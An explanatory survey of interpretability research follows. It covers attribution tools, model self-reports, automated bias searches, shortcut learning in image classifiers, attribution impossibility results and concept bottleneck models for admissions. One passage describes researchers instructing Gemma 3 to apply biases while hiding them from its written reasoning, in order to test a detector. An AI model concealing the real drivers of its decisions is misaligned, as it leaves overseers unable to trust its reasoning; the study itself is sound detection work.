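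Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI coding agent, Claude Code, about 25 hours to improve the evaluator. It tried 78 versions, including ones that used SAE features and attention weights, and found no new source of useful evidence. Its best version beat relevance patching by one or two points of accuracy. In one example, the attribution scores correctly ranked drivetrain, horsepower and colour highest, but GPT-5.1 wrote a rule with only drivetrain and colour, because that rule fitted most cases.

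### Why most of the internal tools did not help

To find out why the tools differed, the researchers collected the scores each tool gave to five fields in 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was scored, then how much more they could explain by knowing whether the model's rule used that field.

For relevance patching, the identity of the field explained 3% of the variation, and its role in the rule explained a further 56%. For plain gradients, the figures were 5% and 19%. The logit lens treats each layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they make most likely. For this method, identity explained 47% and role a further 2%. One way of ranking SAE features gave 33% and 0.2%. The SAE method in the table above reflected neither the field nor its role.

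In the used BMW example, some SAE features had labels such as "describing condition" and "car brands and models". Such features can be active whenever the model encodes a car's condition or brand from the description, so the evaluator can't tell from them whether either one matters to the decision. The gradient scores are more informative here because they depend on what the model uses.

SAE features may still be useful for finding what a model uses, despite this result. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma model, before the researchers planted the rules, so they may have lacked features for the new computation. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, to keep the models closer to the original, did not help. Features have worked better on behaviour that a model learned in its original training. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 features accounted for most of a small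 model's ability to match verbs to subjects, while about 1,500 individual neurons accounted for only half of it.

Pando's models are small, its rules are artificial and every relevant fact has a labelled field. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed on real models. That seems reasonable for the current tools, but the success of relevance patching is harder to generalise to real models, because a real résumé has no list of ten fields and the deciding factor may be something like tone that no single word expresses.

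### Asking a model for its decision weights

Researchers can ask a model why it made a decision without access to its internals, which Barez and colleagues consider the main practical advantage of self-reports. In Pando, the answers were useful when researchers had trained the model to give true ones. Other studies have tested whether models can report what drives their decisions without being trained to.

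Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Leaving out three attributes for simplicity, suppose Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A scores 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.9 for size, and flat B scores 0.3 and 0.2. A is worth 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4 and B is worth 80 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.2 = 16, so Macbeth chooses B. The training data contained 50 such choices per character but not the weights.

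The researchers then asked for the weights in separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights that best explained GPT-4o's choices, and at 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were close to zero, so common sense does not explain the match. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. In GPT-4o, it also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71.

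A model could give an accurate report without consulting the process behind its choices. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning might have taught it Macbeth's tastes as a separate piece of knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and argue that current evidence does not establish that models monitor their own internal states. If decisions and reports depend on separate information, an edit could change how the model decides while it still reports the weights it gave each consideration before the edit.

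In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a shared source. They repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models of several sizes. All the models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the planted weights accurately. An early checkpoint of a tuned version of that model already chose well, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. By a later checkpoint the correlation had risen to 0.83, although the training never included reports.

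The researchers then used attribution to score how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of scores, where 1 means they are the same, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones across 32 pairs of models. The two groups overlapped, so the measure can't determine whether a particular model's report is trustworthy. All the accurate reporters were built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so some of the difference might come from the longer training.

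Models report less reliably on preferences that nobody planted. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5-mini and three other models to choose between two drugs, policies or software tools and to name the attribute that mattered most. A weighted sum of the attributes, fitted to each model's earlier choices, predicted 80.4% of its new ones. The models named the attribute that contributed most to this sum only 61.0% of the time, with rates from 37% to 85% depending on the model and topic. Some mismatches may be errors in the weighted sum, which is only a reconstruction of how the model chooses. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their answers were at least plausible.

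Models also seem poor at noticing edits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation, and none answered better than chance. A linear probe detected the alterations from the same activations with at least 75% accuracy. After fine-tuning for the task, one model learned to report them almost perfectly. An engineer can't confirm an edit by asking a model that hasn't had such training.

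### Finding considerations that a model never mentions

All of these experiments start with a list of possible factors. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that nobody has listed and that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. A language model read 30 of the applications and suggested considerations that might affect the decision. For each consideration, it wrote two versions of many applications, one with more of the consideration and one with less. Another step discarded the 42% of suggestions whose two versions also differed in other ways.

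The test then counts the pairs in which the decision changed in each direction. Suppose that, of 1,000 loan applications, the model approves 70 only in the formal version and 30 only in the informal version. Formal writing then raises approvals by (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points, and a statistical test checks whether a 70–30 split could easily arise by chance. The method reports a consideration if its effect passes this test and the model cites that consideration as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs whose decision changed.

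Across seven models and three tasks, the search found several effects besides those of race and sex. Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two Gemma 3 models. Signs of good English raised them by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking applicants by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Arcuschin and colleagues let the user decide whether such an effect is unfair.

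The researchers also tested the method on planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise a consideration without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. In another 40 cases, they told the model to state the bias openly, and the method correctly flagged none of them. This test is easier than a real search in one respect, because the researchers supplied the considerations. In normal use, the first language model suggests them, and the method can't find any that it misses.

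These searches need only a model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run them on commercial models, but the results don't identify an internal part to edit. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to control outputs through the prompt. Its system adds, removes or replaces one concept at a time, and summarises in plain language which kinds of change produce a chosen result. For example, adding irrelevant variables to maths problems often led GPT-5 to wrong answers but had little effect on o4-mini. Using these summaries to choose further edits made success 1.86 times as likely on average. Because the system searches for edits that produce the chosen result, its summaries describe what can change a model's behaviour, which may differ from what usually drives it.

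## Image classifiers trained to ignore the background

An image classifier can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that predicts the labels of its training images, including the background. In an experiment from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), every bird in the training images appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When shown pictures of only sky or only bamboo, the trained network could tell them apart with 97% accuracy.

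Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Ordinary testing often misses it because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) mentions chest X-ray systems that diagnosed pneumonia using the tags hospitals print on their scans. The tags predicted disease in the training data, but the systems did worse on scans from elsewhere.

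### Penalising the gradient at marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the training signal. A person marks the pixels that should not affect the answer, and training penalises the network for being sensitive to them. For one image, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log p + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢgᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

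- p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
- Aᵢ is 1 if the person marked pixel i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
- gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, meaning the rate at which the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes changes as the pixel's value increases.
- θⱼ is one of the network's weights.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

Training adds up the first two terms over all the images. The last term is a common way to keep weights small.

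Suppose an image has only two inputs, a shape and a coloured patch, and both equal 1. One network computes the score as 2.2 × patch and another as 2.2 × shape. Both give the correct class a probability of 0.9, so the first term of the loss is 0.105 for each, and the last term is also equal. With two classes, the gradient at an input is its weight times (1 − 2p). If the person has marked the patch as irrelevant, the penalised gradient is 2.2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.76 for the patch network and 0 for the shape network. With λ₁ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.76² = 0.31 for the patch network and 0 for the shape network, so training pushes towards the shape network, which has the lower loss.

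Developers normally choose a setting such as λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out images, but those images may contain the shortcut too. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

One test of the method used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small grey square added to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shades were random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. The same kind of network scored 96% on test digits without squares. Marking the squares and penalising their gradients brought accuracy back to about that level.

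Marking pixels takes time, but a few marked images can be enough. In a smaller experiment, two rules predicted the class equally well, and the network always learned the one about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Only 50 marked images were needed when every training batch included some of them.

### Coloured patches on skin images

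The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one pixel, whereas a network may recognise a patch from many pixels together. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore penalises the contribution of a whole group of pixels. Its method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits each layer's output into a part from the group and a part from everything else. The split at the last layer gives the group's contribution to the answer. Training penalises any difference between this contribution and a target the user sets, which is zero for a patch.

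The dataset contained 21,654 images of skin lesions, of which 2,282 showed cancer. About half of the images of harmless lesions included a coloured patch, such as a plaster, but none of the images of cancer did. A program marked the patches by searching for regions whose colour differed from that of typical white skin. The researchers then trained the final layers of a network that had already learned to classify everyday photographs.

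| Training method | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary training, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but on images without patches, leaving the patched images out of training achieved at least half of its gain. The gradient penalty made the network worse, though the comparison may be unfair because memory limits forced the researchers to train that version in small batches and with few settings. The data also didn't include the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it, so the results don't show whether the CDEP network would miss one.

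CDEP is also hard to apply to other kinds of network. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that CDEP needs custom rules for each type of layer, which could rule out networks that use attention, such as language models.

### A zero gradient at a pixel the network uses

A network can depend on a pixel even when the gradient for that pixel is small. Suppose the patch input is always 0 or 1 in the training images, and the network's probability for "harmless" is 0.1 when the patch is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. If the output is flat near both values and rises steeply between them, the gradient and the penalty are zero at every training image, even though adding a patch changes the diagnosis.

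Heo and colleagues found this pattern in a small trained network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. The gradient penalty made the output insensitive to the irrelevant input near each training point, but elsewhere the boundary between the classes still depended on that input. Making the whole function smoother fixed this, but too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

Their alternative is to change the marked pixels during training and penalise wrong answers on the altered images. This tests larger changes than the gradient does, but it becomes less reliable when many pixels are marked, because training can't search all the combinations. Combining the two methods worked best, reducing errors by 20 to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

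Conversely, a network can appear to use pixels that it ignores. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to tell images with one cross from images with two. In the training images, the position of a box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the class, and the researchers swapped the positions in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got the test images wrong. Another network, trained with everything except the crosses scrambled, did well on the test, but its attribution scores still highlighted the box.

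The experiments also used chest X-rays. The hospital or scan angle predicted disease in the training images, but that relationship changed in the test images. Gradient penalties and related methods improved test accuracy, but the networks whose attribution scores best matched the regions marked by experts were not consistently the most accurate. To check whether a penalty worked, a developer therefore needs test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.

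### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these penalties require someone to know what to mark. People often use attribution maps, also called saliency maps, to look for shortcuts. These maps show each pixel's score as a colour or brightness.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. Maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model.

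*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but a person may still be unable to use the map to find a shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images to test whether explanations could detect them. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays made it choose the pre-puberty class more than 85% of the time. In normal networks, the rate was below 10%.

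They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On X-rays with the tag, maps of the faulty network scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps of the normal network, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods revealed it reliably.

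The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend various classifiers of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, the median was 3 among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, so they did not clearly reject it. Among people who had been warned, only one method, TCAV, lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect a particular concept.

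*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both papers evaluate a method by comparing its explanations of networks with and without the shortcut, but an auditor usually has only one network and doesn't know whether it has the shortcut.

### A limit on what attribution scores can show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that some popular attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, cannot reliably show whether a model depends on an input. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as both of these are. In a complete method, the scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions,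 one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

If a model has a single input x, which is 1 in the example and 0 in the baseline, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0).

- One model rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. Its score is 1, although small changes around x = 1 have no effect.
- Another model starts at 1, falls to 0 at x = 0.5, and is back at 1 when x = 1. Its score is 0, although small changes around x = 1 alter the output.

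The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the example, with some of the baseline outside the range of changes that the user cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes any behaviour within that range, combined with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are informative.

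Under these assumptions, any rule that decides from the score whether the model responds to the input satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of flagging a model that responds to the input, and specificity is its worst-case chance of clearing a model that doesn't. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% can have a specificity of at most 10%. Ignoring the scores and guessing "yes" 90% of the time would do equally well.

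This is a worst-case result, so the scores might still work on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did better on some tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests involved changes to single pixels, so the results may not carry over to a hospital tag that covers many.

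*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if some of their inputs are correlated. It also shows that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs instead. In their example, an auditor checks whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. An auditor who already suspects a particular tag can use counterfactual pairs, which require only two runs per image.

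### Finding shortcuts from a network's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts that nobody has named. Their method needs a trained network and a set of audit images labeled with the correct classes, but no labels for backgrounds or other possible shortcuts. It first splits the network's activations into a small dictionary of concepts, eight or ten per class, which resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder.

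The method then examines the network's errors. If the network mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the bird's own features are still in the picture, so the missing evidence is more likely to be a background of water. The researchers calculate a change to the activations that would reduce the error, and check which concepts it switches on or off. A concept gets a high score if the change tends to add it when the network has missed a class and remove it when the network has wrongly chosen that class:

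score = ½ (net share of misses where the change adds the concept + net share of false alarms where it removes the concept)

If the change adds the water concept in 70% of missed waterbirds and removes it in 60% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is 0.65. The researchers treat any concept above 0.55 as a likely shortcut. Without changing the weights, they subtract it from the activations whenever the network runs, then rescale the activations to their original size.

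One test of the method used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training images, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst. Removing the suspected concepts raised this from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%.

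Retraining with labels for the background works much better than the new method. Vitry and colleagues quote worst-group accuracies of 86.7 to 92.9% for three such methods, the best of which retrains only the last layer. Those figures come from a larger network, which may explain part of the gap. The new method is most useful to someone who can't retrain the network or doesn't know what to label.

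The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the intended shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the edit did not remove sex itself. The removed concepts matched sex only weakly, and some seemed to represent the shape and length of the hair, which carry partial information about sex.

The concepts or parts a search finds can also depend on its example images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeating a search many times with random examples left out and keeping only the parts it selects consistently. For African crocodiles, this kept a part that responded to teeth and dropped one that responded to birds. The selected parts were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images than those from a single search. However, this method would probably still keep a shortcut that appears in nearly all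 the examples.

### When colour and shape share the same pixels

The background in Waterbirds occupies different pixels from the bird, and the grey squares in the digit experiment are in the corners. A digit's colour is harder to separate from its shape, because the same pixels show both.

Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network had 0.2% accuracy with or without the gradient penalty, far below the 10% expected from guessing. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. On digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% and CDEP 97.2%.

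Vitry and colleagues ran a similar test in which the colour matched the digit 95% of the time in training. They tried three sets of audit images and compared their method with removing the same number of concepts at random.

| Task and audit images | Worst-group accuracy, unedited | Suspected concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
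| Coloured digits, colours as in training | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Coloured digits, colours unrelated to digits | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Coloured digits, colours reassigned | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

On coloured digits, removing the suspected concepts lowered the worst group's average accuracy with all three audit sets, though by less than a point when the colours were reassigned. The results varied widely between runs. Removing random concepts did more damage, and the suspected concepts correlated with colour, so the search had found something relevant. The researchers think the network represents colour and shape in overlapping directions, so that removing one also removes part of the other.

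Ablating a colour direction can also remove some of the information about shape. Suppose that in a toy layer with two activations, a digit's colour contributes (3, 3) and its shape contributes (0, 2), giving (3, 5). Later layers use both the difference between the activations, which is 2, and the second activation to identify shape. Ablating the colour direction (1, 1) leaves (−1, 1). The difference is still 2, but the second activation now contains only half of the shape's contribution. Later layers that rely on the second activation will make more mistakes unless they are retrained.

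The edit can also harm a network that has no shortcut. When Vitry and colleagues trained a network on digits whose colours were unrelated to their classes, the method still flagged one or two concepts on average. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

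## Assessing applicants only on a list of permitted criteria

An image classifier receives the whole picture, so its designers have to stop it from using the parts they don't want. Designers can instead list the considerations they want a model to use and give it nothing else. A university's list might include mathematics grades, years of work and the strength of a recommendation, but not names or pronouns.

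*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested this approach on 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17.

### When past decisions are unfair

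A model trained on past admissions decisions can also learn the officers' prejudices, just as the model in the postcode example learned from managers who penalised one group. This is called label bias, and it occurs when the labels in the training data differ systematically from what the designers want to predict. It also occurs in medicine, where an algorithm may predict a patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so such an algorithm can underestimate Black patients' needs. Testing it on more cost records would not reveal the problem, because the new records have the same bias.

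To study label bias, Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as correct and added a bias of known size. They raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points, so with b = 1, men ended up an average of 2 points ahead of equally good women. They tried values of b from 0 to 2.5.

They first trained a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum with a penalty on large weights, to predict the biased scores from text embeddings and some structured data. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise a document, and an OpenAI model produced 250 numbers for each of the four types of document. The inputs included no entry for gender.

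Such a model can still learn the bias if the embeddings reveal gender. Suppose an applicant's documents suggest a probability p that the applicant is a man. The best estimate of the bias in that applicant's score is

p × b + (1 − p) × (−b) = 2bp − b

Editing an application to look more male raises p, and the predicted score rises by 2b times the change in p. The researchers used language models to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships such as sororities. On average, p was 0.91 higher for the male version. This gives

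effect of the swap = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The first term is the effect when the labels contain no added bias, and its margin of error is 0.56. The male version of an application should score 1.18 points higher than the female version at b = 1, and 3.91 points higher at b = 2.5. The measured effects broadly matched these predictions. When the researchers selected the top 20% of applicants at b = 2.5, they admitted almost no women. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men had replaced more qualified women.

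### Redacting the applications

A university could try to hide gender before the model reads the application. Isley and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and "he" or "she" with "they". Swapping the gender signals before this redaction has no effect, because both versions become the same text. But a classifier could still predict applicants' gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.3%, compared with 99.6% for the original text and 50% for guessing. The rest of the application contains many weak proxies for gender, and the embeddings preserve them.

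Suppose these remaining details imply a probability of 0.8 that one applicant is a man and 0.3 that another is. With b = 1, the formula 2bp − b adds 0.6 points to the first applicant's score and subtracts 0.4 from the second's. A gap of 1 point remains. As in the postcode example, swapping the explicit signals would not reveal it.

The researchers also tried removing gender from the embeddings, so that none of the numbers in them correlated with it. If this removed all information about gender, women's share of the admitted class would match their share of the applicants, even if women were better qualified on average. In the experiment, this method admitted a lower-scoring class than the permitted criteria did, and swapping the gender signals still had a moderate effect.

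A third repair averages the model's predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This resembles neutralising an attribute after training, which worked in the postcode example because the model had all the relevant inputs. Here it produced a weaker class with substantially fewer women than selection on the permitted criteria did. The likely reason is the −0.64 in the formula. The embeddings probably miss some relevant information that correlates with gender, so the model partly uses gender as a substitute. If women do more public service, for example, and the embeddings capture this poorly, a female name becomes weak evidence of public service. Averaging removes that evidence and lowers women's scores.

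### Scoring each applicant on 396 criteria

The researchers started the list of permitted criteria with the guide that admissions officers use to score applicants. They also watched the officers work, and when a trial model's judgments differed sharply from the officers', they looked for relevant information missing from the list. The final list had 396 criteria: 335 from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. The criteria include grades in microeconomics, clarity of writing, years in each sector and how strongly a recommender endorses the applicant.

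GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each document with the relevant criteria and returned answers in a fixed format. The researchers averaged the answers across each applicant's letters and essays. They trained a ridge regression on these averages and some structured data, using the same biased labels as before.

| Inputs to the model | AUC for predicting gender | Effect of swapping gender signals |
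|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 99.6% | Grows with the bias in the labels |
| Embeddings of redacted text | 81.3% | None, by design |
| Answers on the 396 criteria | 61.7% | Close to zero at every level of bias |

Assessing applicants only on the permitted criteria produced the highest-scoring class and the most balanced mix of men and women of any method tested, at every level of added bias. It did not always do best when the researchers judged the class by earlier grades or entrance tests.

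Adding the ordinary embeddings to the criteria made the model better at predicting the biased labels and worse at predicting the true scores. A university that chose its model by how well it predicts past decisions would therefore choose the one that is worse at predicting the true scores.

The comparison favours the criteria because it treated the officers' scores as the truth, and the researchers had built the list from the officers' own guide, so it should predict those scores well. A second experiment partly addresses this concern by using the first-year grades of students who enrolled in 2024, with a bias in favour of men added. The criteria again selected students with better actual grades than the embeddings did, and the mix of men and women changed much less as the bias grew. This test could only include people the university had already admitted.

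A list of permitted criteria keeps out other considerations, but biased labels can still distort the weights of the criteria on the list. In another experiment, the researchers biased the labels to reward applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalise everyone else. Degree subject is on the list, so the model learned to give it too much weight. Swapping gender signals still had almost no effect, and the model admitted more women than the embedding model did. But as the bias grew, the quality of the admitted class fell, eventually below that of the class the embedding model chose.

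The same limit applies when designers want to add a consideration. They could add a criterion for employment gaps due to disability, but if past officers ignored such explanations, the model would learn to give the criterion no weight, and someone would have to set the weight by hand.

### Concept bottlenecks and corrections

The admissions model is an example of a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as two functions:

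c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first function turns the input x into a list c of values for named concepts, such as years of work. The second computes the output y from those values alone, usually as a weighted sum. In the original design, training uses one loss that compares the concept values with human-supplied labels, and another that compares the output with the correct answer.

Suppose an admissions model computes

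score = 3 + 0.5 × years of work + 2 × grade average

Suppose an applicant has a grade average of 3.5 and six years of work, but the first function omits four years at a charity abroad and counts only two. The score is 3 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 3.5 = 11. An officer who notices the mistake can change 2 years to 6 without knowing how the model processes a résumé, and the score becomes 13. If the cut-off is 12, the applicant is now admitted.

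The university can also delete a concept for every applicant by setting its weight to zero. If it deletes "years of work", this applicant scores 10 whether or not the model finds the missing job.

### Leakage

A correction or deletion works as intended only if each concept value represents just the concept it is named after. Madsen and colleagues describe a failure called leakage, in which training both functions together can add extra information to the concept values because it helps predict the output.

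Suppose one concept is "at least five years of experience", with values from 0 to 1, and the model gives experienced men 0.95 and experienced women 0.85. A check that counts any value above 0.5 as "yes" finds no mistakes. But if the second function multiplies the value by 10, experienced men score one point higher than experienced women. The value therefore also carries information about gender, even though the concept is labeled only as experience.

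One remedy is to use hard scores, rounding both values to 1 to remove the extra point. But rounding also removes legitimate detail. Someone with five years of experience then scores the same as someone with fifteen, which can make the model less accurate. Rounding also cannot remove a pattern across many criteria, such as a combination of courses that more men than women take.

Another remedy is to train the two functions separately. Koh and colleagues trained the first function only to predict the concept labels, and gave the second function the correct labels during training. The admissions model goes further, because GPT-5-mini scores the criteria without being given the admissions scores. The bias in those scores cannot lead it to encode gender in an applicant's years of work. GPT-5-mini could still score men and women differently because of biases from its own training.

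Isley and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-5-mini score the male and female versions of each essay, résumé and letter. If a criterion measures only the quality it is named for, both versions should get the same score. Most average differences were close to zero, but some were detectable. The AUC of 61.7% is a looser measure of leakage, because it also reflects real differences between the men and women who applied, such as their degree subjects. The researchers did not repeat the scoring with a second language model, which might show different differences between versions.

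Automatic scores can also be wrong in ways unrelated to gender. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) asked two models that read both images and text which of two images was redder. The answers sometimes changed when the researchers swapped the images' order. A university that uses a language model to score essays for clarity should run similar checks.

### Side channels

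Named concepts rarely contain everything that helps to predict the output. Designers often add a side channel, which lets other information reach the output directly:

output = f(c) + r(x)

The side channel r can use anything in the input. It usually improves accuracy, but it can also reduce the concepts' effect on the score. If r has learned to estimate years of work from the résumé, the score may change only a little when an officer corrects the years-of-work concept.

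Barbiero and colleagues measured this trade-off in small language models they trained on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They compared an ordinary model with several concept models, all of which used separate training to limit leakage. They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The model with only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of the ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted side channel removed most of this gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third of its previous effect on the next word.

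The researchers also tested a restricted side channel. The concept part learns to predict the output by itself, and the side channel learns to supply only what is missing, without affecting what the concept part learns. An extra training term encourages the full model to respond to a changed concept as the concept part would. This model had the lowest perplexity of the concept models, and changing a concept had about twice the effect it had with the unrestricted side channel. With the side channel switched off, its perplexity was close to that of the model with only concepts.

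These restrictions protect the influence of the concepts but do not exclude other considerations. In the admissions experiment, adding the ordinary embeddings to the criteria created a side channel, and the bias came back through it. A university that wants to use only permitted criteria has to do without a side channel and accept any loss of accuracy. That loss may be small in admissions, where officers can list most of what matters, but it is severe when a model has to predict the next word of any text.

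### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The largest language model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. To label that much text with concepts, the team had language models tag millions of documents, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest.

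Human raters checked a sample of the concept names, covering only 34 concepts. For each concept, they saw words that were unusually common in its text and scored how well various names fitted those words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. In an earlier stage, people judged that 17% of the word lists they saw formed no clear concept.

Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations into three parts:

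activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns 101,196 unnamed concepts by itself to capture what the named ones miss. The last layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that comes from concepts as

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

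where the bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. The average share was 85.1% after the main training, 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. The named concepts therefore account for at most 89.3% of the output by this measure, and possibly much less.

The measure can also understate the remainder's importance. If the named concepts contribute 3 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts −2 and the remainder 1, the share is 5/6, or 83%. But the total score is 2, so the remainder supplies half of it. Counting only the named concepts would give a share of 50%.

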